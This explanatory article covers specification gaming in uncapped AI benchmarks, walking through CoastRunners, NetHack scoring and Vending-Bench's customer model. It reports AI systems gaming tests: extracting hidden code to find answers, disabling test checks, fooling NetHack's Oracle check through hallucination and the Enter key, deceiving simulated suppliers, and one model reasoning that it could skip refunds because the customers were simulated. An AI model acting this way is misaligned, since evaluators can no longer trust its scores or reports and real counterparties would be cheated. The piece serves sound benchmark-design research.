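# Simulator exploits and degenerate strategies in open-ended AI benchmarks

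## Scores without a ceiling, and what counts as an exploit

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Most benchmarks score a system by the share of questions it answers correctly, so the maximum is 100%. Some benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that carry out long chains of actions with tools, use open-ended outcome scores instead. These scores have no fixed maximum and measure what the agent achieved, such as money, points, a speed-up or a rank. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, and its score is the money it has in the bank after a year. An agent playing the dungeon game NetHack collects points. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, entrants compete for rank. Rank fits the definition a little loosely, since nobody can do better than first place, but there is no limit to how good an entry may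 have to be to get there.

Designers use the money or points to measure an intended skill, the ability they say the score reflects. For Vending-Bench, that skill is staying coherent while managing a business over a long period. An agent can sometimes raise its score without the skill because the simulated world has a flaw or the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing. This follows a general pattern called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, in which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

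### Why designers leave the top open

The main reason for leaving scores uncapped is saturation. Once the best systems all score close to full marks, a capped test can no longer tell them apart. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) tested this by scoring published runs from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests built around optimisation problems, in several ways. By contest score, the ten best models fell into three statistically distinct tiers. When each run was graded pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark, all ten models fell into a single tier, although nearly half of all the runs had beaten that human. Giving partial credit below the pass mark did not help separate them, so the missing information was in how far runs exceeded it.

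Raising the pass mark works badly. When Dong and colleagues raised it to the contest winner's level, the newer models separated into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every task. An open-ended score can place weak and strong systems on one scale and still leave room for improvement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports the designers' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the current version of Vending-Bench, roughly four times the leading model's average on the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*.

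How much a designer gains by removing the ceiling depends on the tasks. On MLE-bench, which tests AI agents on past Kaggle contests, medals already separated the top models, and giving credit for results beyond the gold-medal mark blurred the differences because Kaggle metrics produce a few extreme values. Some designers have gone back to a ceiling. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 25 text adventures, mostly from the 1980s. They judged the games' own points a weak proxy for progress through the story, since the games' makers often meant points to reward exploration or replay. They instead scored agents by the percentage of essential checkpoints reached.

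### What one loophole does to an average

A loophole in a capped test can raise a run's score only to full marks, but when scores have no cap, one run can outweigh all the others. In a hypothetical example, a designer runs a model five times on an exam marked out of 100 and five times in a simulated business. The model might find a loophole in the fifth run of each.

| | Exam, maximum 100 | Profit, no maximum |
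|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 60 | $6,000 |
| Run 2 | 55 | $5,500 |
| Run 3 | 62 | $6,200 |
| Run 4 | 58 | $5,800 |
| Run 5, honest play | 65 | $6,500 |
| Run 5, with the loophole | 100 | $100,000 |
| Average, honest play | 60 | $6,000 |
| Average, with the loophole | 67 | $24,700 |

The exam average rises by 7 marks, while the profit average quadruples. A rival model that averages 90 marks and $9,000 without an exploit still leads on the exam but loses its lead in the business, even though four of the exploiting model's five business runs fell well short of $9,000. Raising one run out of n from x to y lifts the average by (y − x)/n. A maximum score limits this increase by limiting y, but without one the increase can be arbitrarily large, and extra runs only dilute it.

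Andon Labs lets readers of its leaderboard switch from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n results), which reduces the loophole's effect on the average. In the example, the loophole raises the geometric mean from about $6,000 to about $10,300 and leaves the median at $6,000. Neither measure helps much if the model finds the loophole in most of its runs. The exam average would also be wrong in that case, but by no more than the difference between the true score and 100.

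Averages over tasks have the same weakness. When Dong and colleagues scored ALE-Bench on a linear scale, 5% of the tasks accounted for 79% of the total. They therefore propose a logarithmic score, log(J/B) ÷ log(R/B), where J is the agent's result, B a baseline and R a strong reference result. They raise scores below 0 to 0 and cap scores at 3, so one task out of n can add at most 3/n to the average. With a baseline of $500 and a reference of $5,000, the $100,000 run in the example would score 2.3, against 1.1 for an honest run's $6,500. But the formula shrinks a real breakthrough just as much as a fake one. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents tune the settings of machine-learning models, limits scores more tightly. Each task counts for between −1 and 1, and an agent that beats the reference gets no more than one that matches it.

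When a score has no ceiling, the way evaluators count exploits can change it greatly. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of new AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Each task is scored pass or fail, but the time horizon has no upper limit. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust, and it judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its contemporaries.

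### The CoastRunners boat

The best-known early example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI's researchers had included CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, in an internal benchmark of racing games. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for moving around the course, but the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with the score as the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

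The game counted the points correctly, so the 20% lead is an accurate record of points collected, but it is worthless as a measure of racing. Anyone who saw only the number would have thought the agent raced better than a human. The agent did show an ability, though not the one the benchmark was meant to measure. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that a researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can raise a given score may fairly count such a result as a success.

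### Simulator exploits and degenerate strategies

Specification gaming is a broad term for behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective but not its purpose. Two narrower terms are more useful for benchmarks with open-ended scores.

A simulator exploit raises the score only because the environment differs from what it imitates. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, a trick that depended on the simulated physics.

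A degenerate strategy is one that scores well while showing little of the intended skill, often within the rules. The term comes from game design. Salen and Zimmerman (2003), in *Breaking the Rules*, a chapter of their textbook on games, apply it to play that exploits a weakness in a game's design to guarantee success. They do not call this cheating, because the player breaks no rule. Skeleton Code Machine's *What is a degenerate game state?*, an essay by a game designer, defines degeneration without reference to the player's motives, as a game collapsing into a simpler one while still following its own rules. The boat race fits this definition well, because it had collapsed into a loop around three targets.

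The two categories overlap, but a degenerate strategy does not need a simulator or a bug. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents start real businesses and compete on real profit. One venture, Exhibit Volume, had lost $18 without making a sale, while another, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. There is no sign that any agent held back on purpose, but as long as ventures lose money, an agent that does almost nothing will rank above one that spends money and finds customers.

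Neither term covers play that is merely surprising. In the second game of its winning match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a pivotal move that astonished human experts, but the move was good Go. Krakovna and colleagues put that move at one end of a spectrum. At the other end they put a robot arm that was meant to stack one Lego block on another. It was rewarded for raising the bottom face of the block, and it earned the reward by flipping the block over. They know of no objective way to draw a line between the two. Human players have had the same argument about Pac-Man. When some found that they could play by memorising patterns of movement, others objected that this violated the spirit of the game, and the memorisers replied that they had found a better and more demanding way to play.

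Tampering with the grader is a separate matter, in which the agent alters or disables the code that computes the score, or the checks that feed it. The CoastRunners agent did not change the scoring code. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and found models that had switched off checks in a program so that its tests would pass. They classify this as "grader gaming", a broader term that covers exploiting any gap in an automatic scoring system.

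### Three tests for hard cases

One test for an exploit is whether the strategy breaks a stated rule. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies largely on this test. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a shortcut that involves an action outside the task's scope or one that the rules explicitly forbid. An evaluator can check for this in the trace, the stored record of everything an agent read, wrote and did in one run. But designers cannot forbid strategies they have not imagined, such as the boat's, which broke no rule.

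One test of an exploit is whether the strategy would work outside the simulator. If it would, the score may still predict something about real use. The test has no clear answer when the environment has no real counterpart, as with NetHack's dungeon.

One way to decide whether a strategy is an exploit is to ask whether the designers would have blocked it had they known about it. NIST's *Background* to Hamin and Edelman's work supports this test, saying that what matters for the validity of a measurement is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. But somebody has to guess what the designers would have done, and designers may answer differently once they have seen which model benefits.

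| Strategy | Breaks a stated rule? | Works outside the simulator? | Designers would close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for targets in CoastRunners | No | No, a real race goes to the first boat home | Yes |
| Crashing a server when the task is to exploit a particular flaw in it | Only if the task forbids it | Yes | Yes |
| Working out the fixed equation behind Vending-Bench's customers | No | No | No, they knew of it |
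| Editing the scoring code | Usually | No | Yes |

The server case comes from Hamin and Edelman, who found that models had succeeded by cheating of this kind in at least 4.8% of the logs from one internal cybersecurity benchmark. Flooding a server until it crashes also works on real servers, but it reveals little about whether the model can find and use the flaw in question. Vending-Bench is the reverse. Real customers don't obey one fixed equation, but the benchmark's designers said openly that an agent could game the simulated ones, and they counted doing so as part of a perfect strategy.

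Which definition of an exploit to use depends on what the reader wants to learn from the score. The designers' intent matters most for judging whether the score reflects the intended skill, because they defined that skill. A reader who wants to know whether an agent could run a real shop should care more about whether its methods work outside the simulator. Someone who needs a model to follow instructions should care most about whether it broke the rules.

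Some conduct is still hard to classify on any of these grounds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their simulated suppliers and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. The agents are told that only the final bank balance counts, and the designers deliberately made some suppliers dishonest. Real suppliers also fall for lies, at least for a while.

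## NetHack: points without progress

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 drawn in text characters. The hero descends through about 50 levels to find the Amulet of Yendor, then has to carry it out and offer it to a god. Players call this ascension, and it is the only way to win. The game generates a new dungeon every time, a player whose hero dies has to start over, and a winning game can last hundreds of thousands of moves. Two numbers describe the hero's progress: the dungeon level, which is the hero's depth, and the experience level, which is the hero's strength and rises mainly through killing monsters.

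In *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues turned the game into a test for AI agents. They would count it as solved once an agent won ten times in a row, with randomly chosen heroes in dungeons it had never seen. They thought this goal out of reach for the foreseeable future, so they recommended comparing agents by the game's own score in the meantime. The score also suited reinforcement learning because it rises as soon as an agent kills a rat, whereas an agent rewarded only for winning might play millions of games without receiving any reward. They called the score a sensible proxy because it reflects depth, kills, gold and knowledge of items, but they doubted that training an agent to maximise it would be enough to win the game.

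### What the score pays for

*Calculation of player's score in NetHack 3.4* (O'Donnell, 2003) sets out the scoring formula. The AI environment runs NetHack 3.6.6, so some small terms may differ.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Killing a monster | 4 × the experience points it gives |
| Identifying a wand, potion or scroll by using it | 10 |
| First minor consultation of the Oracle, a character who sells advice | 21, or 9 after a major one |
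| First major consultation | 210 + 21 × experience level, or 90 + 9 × experience level after a minor one |
| Oddities such as oiling a squeaky floorboard | 4 to 9 |
| Gold beyond the starting amount | 1 per piece, less 10% if the hero dies |
| Deepest level reached | 50 × (level − 1) |
| Each level beyond 20 | 1,000, up to 10,000 in all |
| Ascending | Doubles the total so far |
| Ascending or escaping the dungeon | Extra points for items carried and for pets nearby |

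Down to level 20, reaching a new dungeon level adds no more to the score than killing a few monsters that give 12.5 experience points in total. To illustrate the effect, suppose one hero, the farmer, stays on level 1 and kills whatever appears, which players call farming. Another, the diver, heads for the stairs and fights as little as possible. Their experience points are taken from screens of real games printed by Küttler and colleagues. The farmer gets 921 points, which one hero had after 7,451 turns, and the diver gets 17, which another had after 835. Both die with 100 extra pieces of gold.

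| | Farmer, level 1 | Diver, level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kills | 4 × 921 = 3,684 | 4 × 17 = 68 |
| Depth | 50 × 0 = 0 | 50 × 9 = 450 |
| Gold | 90 | 90 |
| Score | 3,774 | 608 |

The farmer scores six times as much without taking any stairs. To overtake the farmer, the diver would have to reach level 23, where the 1,000-point bonuses have begun to add up. The example somewhat overstates how easily the farmer scores, because the hero with 921 points had gone down to level 6, and earning as much from the weak monsters of level 1 would take longer. Food is also a limit. quiet_NaN, a NetHack player commenting on the forum LessWrong, points out that the occasional goblin corpse won't keep a hero on level 1 from starving.

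The formula also gives a hero who is scoring well little reason to take the stairs. If a hero can expect another 2,000 points from farming the current level, descending for 50 points is worthwhile only if it adds less than 2.5 percentage points to the risk of dying, since 2.5% of 2,000 is 50. Deeper monsters give more experience, which makes descending more worthwhile for heroes strong enough to kill them.

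Early trained agents earned their points in roughly these proportions. In the deepest run by a monk in Küttler and colleagues' experiments, the agent reached level 11 and scored 4,260 points, 500 of them for depth.

### The 2021 challenge

In a 2021 contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, prizes depended on such a formula. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that 483 entrants registered, some to train neural networks and others to write programs by hand. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions (wins), then by median score over the test games, then by mean score. Nobody came close to winning, so the median score decided the order.

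Ranking entries by their median score limited the effect of any single outlier, but it also encouraged degenerate strategies. The test rotated through the game's professions, and a Valkyrie or a Samurai survives much more easily than a Tourist or a Healer. Extra points in a game already above the median do not raise it, so entrants gained most by improving the results of their weakest heroes. Some programs kept the hero on the top levels, away from dangerous monsters. Others quit a game once it had passed a certain score, which left more of the evaluation's limited time for the remaining games. Quitting ended 46% of the games played by RAPH, the best entry that used a neural network, and 44% of those played by the second-best hand-written program. NetHack's rules also slightly favour quitting, because a hero who quits keeps all their gold while one who dies loses about a tenth, according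 to *Scoring*, a chapter of the game's manual.

The organisers ran the game and kept the scores on separate machines from the entrants' code, so these points could only have come from playing the game, not from tampering.

The winner was AutoAscend, a hand-written program with a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry. It switched among strategies such as exploring, fighting and emergency healing, interrupting one to start another when needed. In a fight, it scored 34 possible actions and took the one with the highest score. Its developers found that careful feeding helped a lot, especially for heroes who fight badly. The program fed the hero fresh corpses until he was full, used stored rations when he was hungry, and prayed only when he was about to faint. Waiting that long to pray left little margin for error, and the hero fainted from hunger in 93% of the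 games.

Hambro and colleagues conclude that many teams pursued score at the expense of getting deeper into the dungeon. They suggest that future contests award credit for a series of achievements, as one of the players' own tournaments does. The checkpoints in TextQuests follow the same idea.

The organisers had known that score did not always track progress. By their account, a player can ascend with as few as 12,200 points, although the average over 20,000 winning human games was 6.98 million. The minimum equals the points awarded for depth alone in a dungeon of 45 levels, the fewest the game generates (50 × 44, plus the full 10,000 for levels beyond 20). It does not include the doubling in O'Donnell's list, so the later version presumably does not double the score for every ascension. About one in twenty of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored more than 30,000, over twice the minimum for a win,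 without coming near the Amulet.

Such winners are rare, and they keep their scores down on purpose. Score is still a rough guide to ability across the whole range of players, since the average winner scores over a thousand times AutoAscend's median. It is much less useful for ranking the contest's entrants, who were all near the bottom of that range. A median of 5,300 is only a little above what the NetHack community calls a beginner's score, and at that level a player can gain a few thousand points as easily by staying on the upper floors as by progressing through the game.

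### What players think of farming

Experienced players have an alternative ranking, the Z-score, because the in-game score "is not a reliable measure of ability", according to NetHackWiki's *Z-score* page. The Z-score counts only ascensions, or wins. A player's first win with a given profession is worth 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, so four wins as a wizard and one as a priest come to 3.08. A player who farms points but never wins gets nothing, however long the game lasts. Like the in-game score, the Z-score has no maximum, but each additional win with the same profession adds less than the one before.

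Many players avoid even fights they could win. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) reports that players commonly try to kill as few monsters as possible, because the game generates stronger ones for heroes with a high experience level. The score formula penalises this sensible strategy.

Farming is degenerate because the hero uses the strength it gains only to score more points, not because the hero is cautious. quiet_NaN considers it obviously wise to explore a level before leaving it, except in a race against the clock. A hero who spends a while on level 1 to gain strength may be preparing to win, and the first thousand turns of such a game can look just like a farmer's.

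### Whether training on score produces farmers

An ICLR blog post also reports that many agents trained to maximise score camp on the easy levels. Monsters keep appearing on every level, so the supply of points is unlimited, and the post argues that an optimal score-maximiser would never finish the game. This follows from the scoring formula, provided that the hero can eat and the game has no time limit. Real agents are far from optimal, and their behaviour depends heavily on their abilities.

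In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the score, and it did the opposite of camping. It rushed downwards into danger it was too weak to handle, collecting points for new levels and for the gold it found there. Descending is the quickest way to earn points for a character who cannot win many fights. A second agent, trained on a language model's judgements of game events instead of the score, killed more monsters, lived longer and scored higher.

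Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, give the cleanest comparison because they changed only the available actions and kept the same reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, using the change in score as the reward. The models chose single game commands in one condition, such as a step east, and in another chose among 78 ready-made routines, such as exploring the level or walking to the stairs and going down.

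| Model and actions | Score before and after training | Average deepest level before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, single commands | 22 → 203 | 1.08 → 1.46 |
| Qwen, single commands | 36 → 335 | 1.17 → 1.54 |
| Llama, routines | 178 → 550 | 2.48 → 4.85 |
| Qwen, routines | 216 → 675 | 2.45 → 5.51 |

With single commands, both models multiplied their scores by about nine but still averaged only about half a level below the entrance. Depth contributed roughly 27 of Qwen's 335 points, or 8%. With routines, depth contributed about a third of the points under the same reward, so the score formula does not force an agent to camp. It does let an agent that is bad at finding stairs raise its score substantially without getting any better at finding them. Anyone who followed only the score during training would have seen steady success.

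The results also show how hard it is to infer from a number why an agent behaves as it does. An agent that stays on level 1 may have learned that staying there earns points, or it may simply be unable to find the way down.

### Progression, and whether it rewards recklessness

The most widely used replacement for score comes from Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, a set of game benchmarks for language models. They took a large collection of human games and worked out, for each dungeon level, what share of the players who reached it went on to win. They did the same for each experience level. An agent's progression is the higher of the two shares:

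progression = max(P(win | deepest dungeon level), P(win | highest experience level))

Level 1 on either scale counts as 0% and ascension as 100%, so the measure has a ceiling. Gold and squeaky floorboards don't count, and a kill counts only if it helps raise the hero's experience level.

In principle, the formula rewards reckless descent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the human players who reached dungeon level 10 went on to win, and 0.1% of those who reached experience level 2. A hero who sprints to dungeon level 10 at experience level 2 and dies on arrival scores 5%, the same as a well-equipped hero who got there slowly. Dying doesn't lower the score, because the formula uses only the highest levels reached. Some of the human players were reckless too, which lowers the 5%, but an agent that always dives is much less likely to win than the average player in that group.

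The formula takes the higher of the two shares, so it also rewards farming. Cupiał and colleagues report score, depth and progression side by side, and some pairs of agents in their results reached almost the same progression by playing very different games.

| Agent | Score | Average deepest level | Progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, single commands | 171 | 1.05 | 1.45% |
| Gemma-4-E2B, commands and routines | 104 | 2.36 | 1.37% |
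| Llama-3.1-8B, single commands, trained on score | 203 | 1.46 | 1.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, routines, untrained | 178 | 2.48 | 1.59% |

Gemma-4-31B with single commands hardly ever left the first dungeon level, so nearly all of its 1.45% score must have come from its experience level. The much smaller Gemma-4-E2B got more than one dungeon level deeper on average but scored slightly lower.

Taking the lower of the two shares would remove both incentives, since a hero at level 1 on either scale would get 0%. But it would also penalize players who deliberately keep their experience level low, which is a legitimate way to win. The most accurate measure would be the chance of winning given both levels, but estimating it would require enough human games at every combination, and probably few people have reached dungeon level 10 at experience level 1.

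So far the weakness is mostly theoretical, because nobody in these experiments built an agent to maximise progression. Paglieri and colleagues tested models without training them on the measure, and Cupiał and colleagues trained theirs on score. According to ICLR Blogposts, progression is too sparse to serve as a reward, because it changes only when the hero reaches a new dungeon level or experience level. The flaw would matter more if developers started to compete on the measure or found a way to train on it.

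For training, the post proposes rewarding the number of map squares the hero has seen. The dungeon is finite, so these points run out, and an agent has to keep descending to earn more. The post reports that agents trained this way got significantly deeper. Küttler and colleagues had tried the same reward in 2020 and found little difference, with the monk reaching level 5.5 on average, compared with 5.4 when trained on score. A finite reward removes the incentive to camp for ever, but it cannot make a weak agent strong enough to survive on level 6.

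In the tests by Cupiał and colleagues, GPT-5 with routines did best of 14 models, with a progression of 4.64%, a score of 1,279 and an average deepest level of 5.7. That progression means that humans who got about as far won about one game in 22. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 would win that often, because humans know much better what to do next. The best model in the original BALROG tests in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, reached 1.57%. Most of the difference seems to come from the routines, since GPT-5 managed only 1.78% with single commands. The 14 models did not include the strongest of 2026, so these figures don't show how far the best current agents would get.

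GPT-5's score is also not comparable with AutoAscend's 5,300, because GPT-5 always played a Valkyrie and had to stop after 5,000 steps, whereas AutoAscend had to play every profession. Within one study, reporting several measures is more informative. Averaged over the 14 models, switching from single commands to routines multiplied the score by 3.8, progression by 2.9 and depth by 2.4. The routines help on all three measures, but a reader who saw only the score would have overestimated how much deeper they take an agent. Comparing measures can also expose exploits.

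### Bugs in the game and a hallucinated Oracle

Unlike farming, some NetHack strategies have depended on bugs. Hobbyists were writing programs to play the game long before the 2021 contest, and Hambro and colleagues note that these programs, including BotHack from 2014, often got ahead by exploiting flaws that the game's developers have since removed. The organisers knew of no program that had ever won version 3.6.6. Results from older versions are therefore a poor guide to how a program would do today, which is one reason benchmark designers keep to a fixed version of a game. During tests, Küttler and colleagues also forbid agents to reload a saved game after a mistake or to manipulate the random number generator that decides the outcome of fights and other events.

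A subtler exploit appeared in one of the environment's smaller tasks, finding the Oracle, who lives somewhere between levels 5 and 9. The agent receives a reward only when it stands next to her. Klissarov and colleagues reported a success rate of about 30%, the first meaningful progress by an agent that had not learned from human games. Their method, Motif, uses a language model to judge which of two in-game messages describes the better event, and turns many such preferences into a second reward. Agents trained on the task's reward alone had failed, but an agent trained on both rewards succeeded.

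The researchers watched the successful games and found that the agent almost never left the first level. It waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations, then killed and ate it. A hallucinating hero sees every creature as a random other one, so the agent found a monster, did not attack it and waited for it to look like the Oracle. The task then counted as complete because the environment checked only whether the Oracle's symbol appeared on the screen beside the hero.

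quiet_NaN doubted that this could work so often. With about 385 kinds of monster, the chance of seeing the Oracle on any one turn is about 1 in 385, and a hero would need some 137 turns beside a monster for a 30% chance, since 1 − (384/385)^137 ≈ 0.30. Few beginners' heroes would survive that. The question led one of Motif's lead authors to look again, and he found a second trick. Pressing Enter made the hallucination change without any time passing in the game, so the monster never got a turn to attack. The agent could stand still and press Enter until the Oracle appeared.

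The agent had fooled the environment's check for the Oracle. The language model's preferences rewarded ordinary good play, and agents trained on those preferences alone played much like a careful human. But the preferences also made the agent competent enough to survive, find the mold and discover the trick, which an agent trained only on the task's reward never did. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that were harmless separately produced the exploit when combined. When they reworded the language model's instructions without changing the meaning, the new agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle.

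The strategy broke no rule of the game and did not alter the environment's code, so a check for tampering would have missed it. One extra condition closed the loophole by not counting sightings made while the hero is hallucinating. Motif still did well then, though it succeeded less often.

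## Vending-Bench: customers run by a fixed equation

Unlike NetHack's dungeon, the world of Vending-Bench has a real counterpart, so anyone can compare its simulated customers with real ones. Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, presented the first version in *Vending-Bench* (2025). Andon Labs now runs a second version with less reliable suppliers and a simpler score.

In the current version, Andon Labs gives an agent $500 and has it run a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The agent pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than 10 days in a row. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, orders goods by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

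Each of these jobs is easy, but doing them month after month is hard. In the 2025 tests, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who played for five hours. But in its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept being charged, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Backlund and Petersson designed the benchmark to expose such breakdowns, so the customers only had to respond sensibly to prices, which a short calculation could achieve.

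### Five steps from price to sales

The simulator works out each product's sales once a day, in five steps.

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, makes up three numbers for the product, and the simulator stores them. They are the base sales (units sold on an ordinary day), the reference price (a normal price for the product) and the price elasticity (the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%).
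2. The simulator takes the percentage gap between the agent's price and the reference price, combines it with the elasticity, and multiplies the base sales by the result.
3. It adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month and the weather, so a sunny weekend in June beats a rainy Monday in February.
4. A variety multiplier rewards a good range of products and penalises an excessive one, by up to half.
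5. The simulator adds random noise, rounds the result and keeps it between zero and the number of units in stock.

Andon Labs lists the same influences on sales for the current version: the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price.

Backlund and Petersson describe the second step in words, without a formula. The simplest reading is that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, and the example below assumes this. Take a drink with base sales of 10, a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of −1.5, which costs the agent $0.80. On an ordinary day, leaving out noise and the other multipliers, a price of p dollars gives:

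sales = 10 × (1 − 1.5 × (p − 2)/2) = 25 − 7.5p

profit = (p − 0.80) × (25 − 7.5p)

| Price | Units sold per day | Profit per unit | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 13.75 | $0.70 | $9.63 |
| $1.80 | 11.5 | $1.00 | $11.50 |
| $2.00 | 10 | $1.20 | $12.00 |
| $2.07 | 9.5 | $1.27 | $12.03 |
| $2.50 | 6.25 | $1.70 | $10.63 |
| $3.00 | 2.5 | $2.20 | $5.50 |

Sales reach zero at $3.33. When sales fall in a straight line as price rises, the most profitable price is halfway between the unit cost and the price at which sales stop, so here it is about $2.07.

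The best price earns only 3 cents a day more than the reference price, or about $12 a year. Exact pricing matters more for products with a different elasticity. If the drink's elasticity were −0.5, customers would accept much higher prices. The best price would be $3.40, and the profit would be $16.90 a day, about 40% more than at the reference price.

The variety multiplier can matter more than any single price. If a machine sells eight drinks like this one and adding four more cuts the multiplier from 1 to 0.6, total sales fall from 76 units a day to about 68. An agent that always fills every slot with something new would never discover this.

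### Recovering the curve from two prices

The agent sees its own sales but not the three stored numbers. Because a straight line has only two unknowns, average sales at two prices are enough to find it. Suppose the agent sells an average of 11.5 drinks a day during a week at $1.80 and 7 a day during a week at $2.40. Sales fell by 4.5 when the price rose by $0.60, which is 7.5 drinks per dollar. Extending the line back to a price of zero gives 11.5 + 7.5 × 1.80 = 25 drinks a day. The agent can now use the line to calculate the best price without having tried it.

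Noise, rounding and changes in the weather make this harder in practice. Comparing whole weeks removes the effect of weekdays and weekends. The agent also has to keep the drink in stock, or an empty slot will look like weak demand. But small errors cost little, because profit hardly changes near its peak. If noise turned the two averages into 11.9 and 6.7, the agent would settle on $1.99 and earn about 5 cents a day less than it would at the best price.

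Testing a third price would show whether the line is straight. Economists often assume instead that a given percentage change in price always has the same percentage effect on sales. Under that assumption, sales of the same drink would be 10 × (p/2)^−1.5, and the best price would be $2.40. An agent that assumed a straight line could misprice the drink by 33 cents, although that mistake would also cost little.

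Some models did a little of this analysis in 2025. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked average daily sales and noticed that they rose at weekends, which the human player did not do. GPT-4o mini sold more units than the human, 473 against 344, but charged too little and finished with $582, compared with the human's $844.

### Where business analysis ends

Trying two prices and comparing the results would be useful at a real vending machine, and a benchmark of business management ought to reward it. The agent starts solving an equation when it relies on something that is true only of the simulator. A shopkeeper who had tried $1.80 and $2.40 would be unwise to predict sales at $3.20 by extending a line through those two results, or to assume that the line would still hold next winter. An agent that knew the simulator's formula, and knew that its stored numbers stay the same, could do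 both.

The choice of products offers a larger opportunity. GPT-4o guesses the three numbers for whatever the agent decides to stock, and these guesses are never checked against real sales. Suppose GPT-4o gives a $40 gadget base sales of 2 a day and an elasticity of −1, and the agent can buy it for $20. The best price is $50, at which the gadget earns $45 a day, nearly four times as much as the drink. If people walking past a real machine would buy only one gadget a month, almost all of that profit is a simulator exploit. But the agent might have found the gadget as a good shopkeeper would, by putting a few unusual products on sale and reordering whatever sold. The trace would look the same whether or not real customers wanted the gadget, so only sales from a real machine could show whether the profit came from an exploit.

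The published steps also leave out much of how real customers behave:

- **Memory.** Someone who found the machine empty or overpriced yesterday is just as likely to buy today. An agent could charge $3 for a month and return to $2.07 without losing any regular customers.
- **Substitution.** The price effect works on each product separately, so cheap cola takes no sales away from expensive cola.
- **Willingness to pay.** Hot weather multiplies sales at every price by the same factor, so the best price for a cold drink is $2.07 in a heatwave and $2.07 in the rain. Only the amount to stock changes.
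- **Changing tastes.** A product's appeal varies with the calendar and the weather but never wears off.

In the current version, unhappy customers can write to the agent and demand refunds, but none of the five published steps makes later sales depend on whether the agent pays. At a real machine, unpaid refunds could drive regular customers away. According to Petersson's conference talk *Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation.

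Predictable customers have the advantage that every model faces the same rules. Andon Labs has also put AI agents in charge of real businesses, including a café in Stockholm. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000 there, and profits improved modestly after GPT-5.5 replaced it. But Gemini ran the café while newspapers were covering its launch, so Petersson warns against reading much into the comparison. He describes a choice between simulations that models can recognise and real-life conditions that can't be repeated. He is experimenting with simulations that start from the recorded history of a real business.

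### A perfect strategy and a merely good one

Backlund and Petersson expected agents to learn how the simulation worked. They wrote in 2025 that the benchmark would be saturated once models consistently understood and used its underlying rules to get rich, with little variation between runs.

In the perfect strategy that Andon Labs describes for the current version, the agent would game the sales equations to keep the machine in its best configuration, stock extremely valuable goods, and talk its suppliers down to a price of zero. Free goods are conceivable because language models play the suppliers, and an agent may be able to manipulate them. Andon Labs states that the score has no ceiling.

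For the drink, knowing the exact demand curve adds 3 cents to the daily profit earned at the reference price. Halving the unit cost to $0.40 raises the best possible daily profit from $12.03 to $16.13, and getting the drink free raises it to $20.83. Only more valuable goods can raise profit beyond that. When goods are free and the other numbers stay the same, profit is proportional to the reference price, so a $200 product would earn a hundred times as much as a $2 one. The score has no maximum because the rules don't limit how valuable the goods can be, and GPT-4o may keep assigning them buyers.

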